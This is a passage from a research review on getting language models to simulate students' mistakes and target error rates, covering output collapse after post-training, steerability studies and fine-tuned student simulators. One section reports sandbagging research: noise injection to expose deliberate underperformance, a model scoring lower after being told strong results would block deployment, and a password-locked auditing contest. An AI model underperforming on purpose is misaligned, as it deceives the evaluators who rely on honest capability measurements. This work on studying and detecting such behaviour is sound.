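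### Observations that fit more than one explanation

Suppose a model is asked to imitate a pupil and gives the right answer on every run, with a wide logit gap and no refusals. Collapse would produce this result, but so would silently ignoring the request or wrongly estimating that the pupil would get the question right. Asking the model to describe the pupil would reveal the wrong estimate. To separate the other two causes, the evaluator can put a random number in the prompt with a rule for using it to choose the answer. A collapsed model can follow the rule, but a model that won't give wrong answers will still give right ones.

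A wide logit gap is normal on an easy question, since a model should give 9 a much higher logit than any other answer to 5 + 4. The gap's width is therefore less informative than how much it changes with the requested error rate.

The base model's result can also be misleading, because its default error rate may happen to match the target. Asking for two rates, such as 10 and 50 per cent, shows whether its error rate changes with the target. The base and tuned models should also get the same example questions.

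A wrong answer that recurs on every run may be deliberate or an honest mistake. If the model gets the question right under normal instructions, the request for errors caused the mistake. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that models told to underperform drift towards certain answer positions. If the wrong answers stay in the same position after the options are shuffled, the model is choosing by position and its errors are weak evidence of what it knows.

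A model that replies "I don't know" may honestly not know the answer, may be refusing, or, when asked to imitate a knowledge gap, may be playing the role fairly faithfully.

### Training a model towards one side

The recognition test in the table is based on one that Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They studied whether post-training changes only a model's default answers or also its ability to give other answers on request.

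Their main data set, CDEval, has 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism, and each answer represents one side of a value. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each value, which gave twelve training runs per model. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the other 1,536, which included every question about work and family.

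They took three measurements throughout training. The first was how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt was neutral. The second was steerability, where the prompt described one side and told the model to answer accordingly. The third was recognition, where the prompt gave the same description but asked which answer expressed it. For steerability and recognition, a question counted only if the model succeeded for both sides. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning, as percentages of the test questions.

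| Measurement | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Recognises the answers for both sides | 76 | 11 | 94 |

The first figure has to be 50 because the researchers averaged over runs towards opposite sides. The losses were just as large on questions about work and family, which the model had not seen in training.

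Dierking and colleagues call a steering failure a "can't" failure if the model also fails to recognise the answer, and a "won't" failure if it recognises the answer but doesn't give it. They found that "won't" failures were a small share, and the final figures in the table imply about one in ten. Even that may overstate refusal, because a collapsed model that recognises an answer but never chooses it would also count as "won't". The test compared only the probabilities of the two answer letters, so the model could not refuse in words.

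The last column shows the results after the researchers trained the collapsed models further on recognition questions alone. Steerability and recognition both rose above 90 per cent after a few updates, and the models mostly kept their trained default. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks.

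There are also reasons to doubt that a "can't" failure means the model has lost the knowledge. A model that guessed would pass both halves of the recognition test on 25 per cent of questions, and one that always picked the trained side would pass on none. The score of 11 per cent suggests that the model often picked the same answer whichever side the prompt described. If so, the collapse had spread to the recognition question. Written answers also give reason for doubt. The researchers removed the options and told the final models to argue for the untrained side. A language model acting as judge gave the answers an average of 5.12, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the instruction. The average had fallen from 6.28 before training, but the answers still leaned towards the requested side.

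The recognition test can also miss abilities that a model has, so failing it is weaker evidence than passing it. Before training, Llama followed instructions for both sides on 88 per cent of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76 per cent, so on at least 12 per cent it followed both instructions but failed the test. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on political survey questions towards the majority view of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent.

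The effect of preference tuning on steerability and recognition depended on how strongly the KL penalty held the model to its starting point. Dierking and colleagues define β as the inverse of the penalty weight used in the earlier formulas, so the values here are converted. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default collapsed almost completely at every weight they tried. Steerability and recognition both stayed above 80 per cent at a weight of 2 but fell below 25 per cent at 0.05. A model can therefore have an almost completely one-sided default and still give the other answer when asked.

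In the RLHF runs, the researchers also varied how much the raters disagreed. At the weakest penalty, the model chose the trained side by default on 92 per cent of questions when the raters were unanimous, and on 93 per cent when a quarter of the preferences went the other way. When the preferences split 55 to 45, it did so on 70 per cent. This fits the earlier result that preference tuning amplifies a majority.

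For prompts where variety is wanted, the researchers propose maximising the usual reward minus the KL penalty, while keeping the shares of different perspectives close to a target that the developer sets. At the optimum, only those shares differ from ordinary RLHF, and the relative odds of responses within each perspective are the same.

### From values to wrong answers

Dierking and colleagues left out questions with right and wrong answers because they wanted both answers to be reasonable. We can therefore only infer whether their result extends to target error rates.

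Ordinary post-training is similarly one-sided because it favours the right answer on nearly every factual question. The smallest model that Farajidizaji and Raina tested usually chose the correct option even when told not to, as a model that has lost steerability might.

But a model only has to know the right answer to recognise a wrong one, and training on right answers should make that easier. Recognising the collectivist answer to a question is different, because the model has to match a description to an option. The largest model in the same study almost always avoided the correct option when told to. Inability is therefore unlikely to explain why a strong model misses a target of 30 wrong answers in 100, when any wrong answers will do.

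The result is more likely to carry over when the model is asked to make a particular person's mistakes. For example, an evaluator could ask the model which of four options Raphael, the third-grader with the subtraction misconception, would choose, and separately ask it to answer as Raphael. If the model passes the first test and fails the second, it can work out the mistake but doesn't produce it. If it fails both, it may not have understood the misconception.

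The training was also much narrower than ordinary post-training. Each run went three times through 219 to 254 questions about a single value, all in the same two-option format. Commercial post-training includes many kinds of instruction, some of which ask for unusual answers, and this may protect steerability. A direct test would be to train a model only on right answers, with increasing pressure, and measure how well it could still recognise and give a wrong answer on request.

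### Where people agree and where they differ

Post-training can also help a model match a target. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured both the benefit and the harm in *SIMBENCH*, a test of how well models predict the way groups of people answer multiple-choice questions. It combines 20 data sets, which include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles and some factual questions. The score is based on total variation distance:

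S = 100 × (1 − distance from the human answers / distance of an even split from the human answers)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than giving every option an equal share scores 0. In practice, the denominator is an average over the whole data set, which avoids dividing by zero when people split evenly across the options. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

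The researchers compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. They grouped the questions by how much people disagreed, measured by entropy from 0 (everyone gave the same answer) to 1 (an even split). Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8, tuning lowered the score. The correlation between disagreement and the gain from tuning was −0.94.

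If each answer on a test is either right or wrong, an error rate of 30 per cent gives an entropy of 0.88, slightly above the point where tuning starts to hurt. An error rate of 24 per cent is at about that point, and one of 5 per cent, with an entropy of 0.29, is well within the range where tuning helps. This is only a rough guide, because most of the questions are about opinions and choices, and many have more than two options.

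Hu and colleagues then used a statistical model to split the average effect of tuning, a net gain of 4.72 points, into two parts. Tuning lowered the entropy of the predictions by 0.11, and each unit of entropy added 15.6 points, so the loss of entropy reduced the score by 1.74 points. The other part was a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute mainly to better instruction-following.

The split is less certain than these figures suggest, because the researchers tested base and tuned models differently. They read base models' probabilities for the answer letters, but asked tuned models to state what percentage of the group would choose each option. This difference in method may have contributed to both the 6.46-point gain and the fall in entropy. When they read the letter probabilities of tuned models instead, every model they tried scored much lower, and many scored far below zero. The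 net gain therefore applies to tuned models that are asked to describe a distribution, and a user who samples answers from the same models could see a loss.

The different training stages of OLMo 2 allow a fairer comparison, because all the tuned versions stated percentages.

| OLMo 2 size | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
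| 13 billion | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

DPO improved the descriptions in the two larger models and made them worse in the smallest. But in the OLMo 2 experiment by Jang and colleagues, DPO made sampled answers less faithful to the requested shares. Preference tuning can therefore improve a model's description of a target while making its samples worse, so the first table lists these measurements separately.

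A poor description can also come from a lack of knowledge that has little to do with post-training. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know basic statistics about the US population, such as how many people of a given age have diabetes. For questions that specify one characteristic, such as age, the best models scored 22 on a similar scale from 0 to 100 when they answered as if about one person, and 41 when they stated the probability. With two to five characteristics, the best scores were 17 and 33.

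Tuned models did at least as well as their base versions in every model family that Plečko and colleagues compared. Going back to the base model therefore brings no improvement, which matches the table's prediction for a model that hasn't learned the target. A simulated class could fail for the same reason if the model has never learned how often ten-year-olds get a certain kind of question wrong.

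### Adding noise to find hidden knowledge

A model may score low because it lacks the right answers or because it is withholding them. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues proposed a way to tell which. They added small random numbers to a model's weights and ran the evaluation again. The noise should usually lower the score. But if the model is underperforming on purpose, the noise may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the knowledge, and the score would then rise.

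They increased the noise in 100 small steps, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and divided the best score by the score without noise. The table shows some of these ratios.

| Model and test | Told to do its best | Told to underperform |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, school arithmetic | 1.14 | 1.80 |
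| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |

In another test, Mistral Large received no instruction to fail, only a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 66.6 per cent of 30 arithmetic problems, while two of the noisy versions solved all 30.

The ratios exaggerate the difference between the two conditions because a lower starting score allows a larger ratio. The maximum is 1.11 for a model that starts at 90 per cent and 10 for one that starts at 10 per cent. On a four-option test, noise that only made the answers random would raise a score of 10 per cent to about 25, a ratio of 2.5, without revealing any knowledge. The final score is therefore more informative than the ratio. The comparison here was with the same model doing its best, but a weak model with the same low score would be a better control.

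Later work was less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained five models, some to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team classified one model correctly in the first round and two in the second, when it could also train the models. The researchers tried adding noise only after the contest, when they knew the answers. This showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have changed the result.

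Training worked better than noise for recovering hidden ability. Training on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in every underperforming model. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues add that models with a password may be easier to restore than ones that underperform for other reasons. The rapid recovery in the recognition experiment is similarly ambiguous, because brief training can make existing knowledge easier to use, whatever was blocking it.

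### The table applied to an invented case

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to get 30 per cent of a 100-question multiple-choice test wrong. Each question has four options. The evaluator sends each question ten times, in separate calls, at a temperature of 1. Of the 1,000 replies, 900 are right, 60 are wrong and 40 are refusals. The error rate is 6 per cent, which is 24 percentage points below the target.

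| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Score under normal instructions | 96% right |
| Questions answered correctly in all ten calls | 84 of 100 |
| Typical logit gap between the right answer and the next | 6, or odds of about 400 to 1 |
| Told to choose any wrong option | Avoids the right answer on 97 of 100 questions |
| Asked to list 100 results that meet the target | Marks 30 as wrong |
| Base model, asked for 30% errors | 32% wrong |
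| Base model, asked for 10% errors | 31% wrong |
| Given a random number and told to err if it is below 0.3 | 27% wrong, 3% refused |

Refusals explain at most 4 of the 24 percentage points missing from the error rate, because counting every refusal as a wrong answer would raise the rate only to 10 per cent. Inability explains very little, because the model knows nearly all the right answers, can avoid them when told to, and can describe the target.

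The repeated answers point to collapse. The model answered 84 questions correctly in all ten calls, but random errors at a rate of 30 per cent would have left only about 3. A model that silently ignored the request could also produce this figure, but this one readily gives wrong answers when told to. The random number confirms collapse, because it raises the error rate from 6 to 27 per cent. Difficulty choosing at random therefore accounts for about 21 points of the 24-point shortfall, and the remaining 3 match the refusals.

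The base model's error rate hardly changes when the evaluator asks for 10 per cent instead of 30, so its apparent success at hitting the target is a coincidence. Its score is therefore no evidence that post-training removed an ability to follow the requested rate.

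## Models trained to hit a chosen level

A model that misses a target error rate under every prompt tried may still reach it after further training. If a modest amount of training is enough, the earlier misses did not come from a fixed limit, such as the model's size or permanent damage from post-training. But the training may have taught the model something new, in which case its success is weak evidence of what a better prompt could have achieved.

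### Uncovering a skill or teaching one

To separate these cases, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much usable information a model takes from its training data. They start from the model's loss on each example, which is also the number of bits needed to encode the answer using the model's predictions. They add up the losses as the model meets each example for the first time, then subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

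excess description length = Σ (loss on example i before training on it) − n × (final average loss on new examples)

A large improvement with little total information gained suggests that the model already had the skill. In that case, the information gained per example falls steadily as the data set grows. When training teaches a new skill, the gain per example can rise at first, because the model may have to learn several parts of the skill before any of them helps with new examples.

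By this measure, a random error rate should take few bits to learn. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.999, and 30 per cent of the answers in the training data are wrong at random. Encoding whether an answer is right or wrong takes about 3.0 bits per answer at first, and 0.9 bits once the model has learned the rate. If ten examples were enough to learn it, the extra bits would total at most about 21. Learning which mistakes children make on hundreds of questions would take many more.

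Experiments on ordinary skills support the distinction. *Bits That Count* reports that a single training example sometimes brought out a large share of a model's best performance, while teaching a new skill took orders of magnitude more information. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. In *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning was the best way to bring out abilities that researchers had hidden behind a password.

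The boundary is not sharp, though. In an experiment described by Donoway and colleagues, a model that was first taught a related skill needed 10 to 100 times less information for the target task. Fast early progress can also come from learning the answer format, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their analysis covers supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning. The studies of simulated students don't report how much information their models needed, so the amount and variety of their training data are only a rough guide.

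### Mixing a strong model with a weak one

In *PS²*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) set a simulated student's level with a number instead of a description. They combine a stronger Llama model (3 or 8 billion parameters) with a weaker one (1 billion).

The researchers first make the small, weaker model worse by training it to make student-like mistakes. GPT-4o writes wrong solutions to a set of questions, some based on a misunderstood principle and others on a badly executed step, and the researchers fine-tune the model on them. On 12 ÷ (−4), a version trained only on solutions with misunderstood principles ignored the minus sign and answered 3.

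The program then mixes the two models' logits at every token:

mixed logits = (1 − p) × weak model's logits + p × strong model's logits

Suppose the answer is a single token, and the right answer's logit is 3 below the highest-scoring wrong answer's in the weak model but 5 above it in the strong model. If the mixture gives the strong model's logits weight p and the weak model's 1 − p, the gap is −3 + 8p, so the right answer scores higher once p exceeds 0.375. On a harder question, where the weak model's gap is the same but the strong model favours the right answer by only 1, p must exceed 0.75. At p = 0.5, the mixture gets the first question right and the second wrong.

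The program always picks the token with the highest mixed logit, so it chooses its errors without random sampling. The method therefore still works when the model's output diversity has collapsed. The score at a given p depends on how many questions have switched to the right answer.

To reach a target score, the researchers run the mixture at evenly spaced values of p and keep the value whose score is closest. The score need not rise with p on every question, since the weak model may know some answers that the strong one doesn't. The paper proves only that the mixture becomes more like the strong model as p rises, and the proof has the direction of the divergence backwards. In practice, higher levels scored higher with three, five or seven levels. Prompts that named a level sometimes produced the reverse order.

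Simulated students matched real students moderately well. On 422 mathematics questions from Eedi, the correlation between simulated and real difficulty was 0.44 with the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.45 with the larger one, compared with 0.38 and 0.36 for prompts that named a level. On short-answer science questions the correlations were only 0.19 to 0.28, and prompting did better in one of four comparisons.

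Liu, Wen and colleagues also compared the meaning of whole answers with real students' answers, but only in science. On one set of questions, the distance from the students' answers was 33 with the trained weak model, 37 with an untrained one, and 44 when the researchers added noise to the strong model. The invented errors therefore helped somewhat. They didn't test whether, in mathematics, the mixture picks the same wrong options as pupils, or list the target scores beside the scores achieved.

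### A separate simulator for each student

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a separate simulator for each student on real records. One student rarely provides enough data, so they first train Qwen3-4B on the pooled records of 100 chess players, 200 learners of English or 200 mathematics students. They then train a copy further on each simulated student's own records and test it on that student's later records.

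The table gives scores out of 100. The chess score is how often the simulator predicts the player's actual move. The mathematics score is how often it picks the student's answer from four options, which include other students' common answers. The English score is how closely its essays match the learner's rate and types of error. The baseline for chess is Maia2, a network trained to predict human moves. The baseline for the other subjects is the untrained Qwen model.

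| Subject | Pooled records | Records per simulated student | Baseline | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 23 | 52 |
| English writing | 7,800 | 73 | 51 | 51 | 56 |
| Mathematics | 23,400 | 153 | 49 | 61 | 64 |

The mathematics result is weaker than it looks. Students answered 70.6 per cent of the test questions correctly, so a model that always answered correctly would score 71 and beat StudentSim. Like the earlier comparisons with a collapsed imitator, this measure favours a model that always gives the most likely answer. A simulator that had the right error rate but made mistakes unrelated to the students', picking at random among the wrong options, would score about 53. StudentSim scored higher, so it has probably learned something about individual answers, but its score doesn't show whether it makes the right number of mistakes.

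The chess comparison with GPT-5.4 is uneven because StudentSim's prompt included the five moves Maia2 rated most likely and GPT-5.4's did not. The gain over Maia2, from 45 to 52, is more informative. Maia2's predecessor, Maia, already showed that training can target a level of skill. Its developers trained a separate network for each band of player ratings, and these networks reproduced typical human mistakes at each level.

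In English, half of the score comes from the total number of errors per 100 words and half from seven types of error. A simulator that makes 5 errors where the learner makes 10 gets half marks for the total. If neither makes any errors of a given type, the simulator gets full marks for that type, which may partly explain the untrained model's score of 51.

Two further chess experiments help to separate teaching from uncovering. In one, the researchers replaced the pooled records with one player's 1,000 records repeated a hundred times, with the same number of training steps. Averaged over three players, the share of moves the simulator predicted fell from 51 to 46 per cent. The simulator was evidently learning from the variety of players, which looks like teaching.

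Learning to respond to a tutor took much less data. When none of the pooled records included a tutor's comment, the simulator found the recommended move 17 per cent of the time when given one. When 2.5 per cent of the records included comments, it found the move 83 per cent of the time, and larger shares added little. This looks more like an existing ability or a quickly learned format.

After a tutor's comment, the finished simulators corrected 91 per cent of chess mistakes and 92 per cent of mathematics mistakes, compared with 72 and 71 per cent for GPT-5.4. But this measure counts correct answers regardless of what the real student would have done. Do and colleagues found that models prompted to act as pupils already abandon misconceptions too easily, so a higher rate may be less realistic.

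### Invented misconceptions

Ross and Andreas, in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, train a model on mistakes without collecting any from students. Their method, MISTAKE, links each wrong answer to a misconception that could have produced it:

1. A model invents three wrong answers to a question. Asked for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, it might give 17 instead of 27.
2. A second model infers a misconception behind the answer, such as believing that the range is the largest number.
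3. A simulated student answers the question again, given only that misconception.
4. If the student also gives 17, the example gets more weight in training. If the student gives the correct answer, the program discards the example.

The researchers fine-tune the second model and the simulated student on the results, use them to generate new examples, and repeat this for four rounds. All the models start as Llama 3.1 8B. The test uses wrong answers and misconceptions that teaching experts wrote for Eedi questions.

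Training raised the simulated student's accuracy at giving the expected wrong answer from 40.8 to 44.4 per cent, a relative gain that the paper describes as a 9 per cent improvement. Guessing at random among the three wrong answers would score 33 per cent. Llama solves 69.4 per cent of the questions correctly, so most of the gap between the two accuracies remained.

The consistency check was more useful for inventing wrong options, where the share that matched an expert's rose from 22.6 to 37.1 per cent. When applied to GPT-4.1 without training, the check raised the share from 44.7 to 49.0 per cent.

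The small gain in simulation fits the earlier explanation that models lack knowledge of the mistakes learners make. The check removes misconceptions that don't lead to the invented answer, but it would keep a coherent misconception that no child holds. It also doesn't measure how common a mistake is.

### Too little variety and too much

A simulator with a realistic average can still give answers that vary too little or too much. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They divide the model's probability by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means too little variety and a ratio below 1 means too much. If human answers split 70/30, the human probability is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that always gives the same answer would then have a ratio of 1.72,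 and one that splits its answers evenly between the two options would have a ratio of 0.86.

The experiments tested four small, already post-trained models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large opinion surveys. Before further training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to human variety, at 0.99 to 1.10. Supervised fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 real answers brought every model within 10 per cent of the human level on every survey.

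The models' starting points were more mixed when the task was writing programs. Compared with programs that people had submitted, both Gemma models' programs were too alike and both Qwen models' were too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on the human programs moved all four models' ratios closer to 1.

Small data sets could make results worse. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered with more data. Sampling error is one possible explanation. For example, people might split evenly between two answers, while small training sets leave half the models at 70/30 and half at 30/70. The average across models is still even, but two answers from any one model match 58 per cent of the time instead of 50. Other errors can make answers match less often, such as when a model gives too much probability to answers that people rarely choose.

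If the fit keeps improving with more data, the variety must approach the target. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the two matching probabilities differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. At a divergence of 0.01, for example, they differ by at most 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning directly reduces this divergence.

The right amount of variety doesn't guarantee the right answers, since a 30/70 split has the same matching probability as a 70/30 split. The researchers therefore also measured total variation distance on the surveys. The median distance fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11, although this comparison included people whose answers were in the training data. For people whose answers the researchers had not used at all, it fell from 0.38–0.80 to 0.19–0.28. Some of these groups had only five answers per question, which inflates the distance.

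These results show that tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. They don't conflict with the Olmo 3 results, which compared each model with its own base model instead of with people, because a model can lose variety in post-training and still be more varied than human programmers. The evidence suggests that ordinary post-training usually narrows answers, while supervised fine-tuning on enough representative data can widen them again.

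Preference tuning is different because more data does not necessarily remove the gap. At the optimum in the earlier worked example, 0.3 per cent of answers are wrong even with unlimited data. Two answers would then match about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent at a 70/30 target. Skobelev and colleagues separate this part of the gap from estimation error in theory, but don't test it experimentally.

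### What each method needs and matches

| Method | What it needs | Average | Spread | Individual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS² (Liu, Wen and colleagues) | Invented errors, plus average scores to set the level | Set by choosing p | Can produce ordered levels | Not tested on pupils' wrong options |
| StudentSim (Yang and colleagues) | Real records from many students and from each one simulated | Partly tested, through error rates in English | One model per student, but no comparison of score spreads | Partial match in chess and mathematics |
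| MISTAKE (*Learning to Make MISTAKEs*) | Questions, right answers and invented errors | Not a target | Not a target | 44% match when given the misconception |
| Survey fine-tuning (Skobelev and colleagues) | Thousands of real answers | Close match to groups' answer shares | Close match within each question | Not a target |

The survey study gives the best evidence that collapse is reversible. Its models were trained on 3,000 examples, too few to learn each of the 18,270 combinations of question and demographic group in the largest test separately, so they must have learned something more general about how much people's answers vary. The study doesn't show that the models could have matched people from a prompt alone. Repeating this experiment for school tests would require pupils' answers, and questions that the model had not seen in training.

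The distribution-matching objective proposed by Dierking and colleagues requires the least data because it needs only the desired shares. It could in principle train a model to make random errors 30 per cent of the time, but a single overall rate does not specify which questions a child would miss. The working-memory limit needs no training, but it suits only questions about a text.

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), models fine-tuned on real students' responses came closer to real students' rate of correct replies than prompted models, which were right too often. But the fine-tuned models replied in much the same way whichever student they were simulating, while the real students ranged from very brief to very talkative.

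Low levels can also remain difficult to match after training. *SWIM* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to write essays at a requested level made 84 per cent fewer grammatical errors than students at low levels, but only 5 per cent fewer at high levels. Claude, when prompted, came closer to the weaker students' overall error rate, but mainly by adding spelling and capitalisation mistakes to overly simple sentences. Training should generally also be able to bring a strong model closer to a weaker model's errors, but results from students are only indirect evidence of how close it could get.
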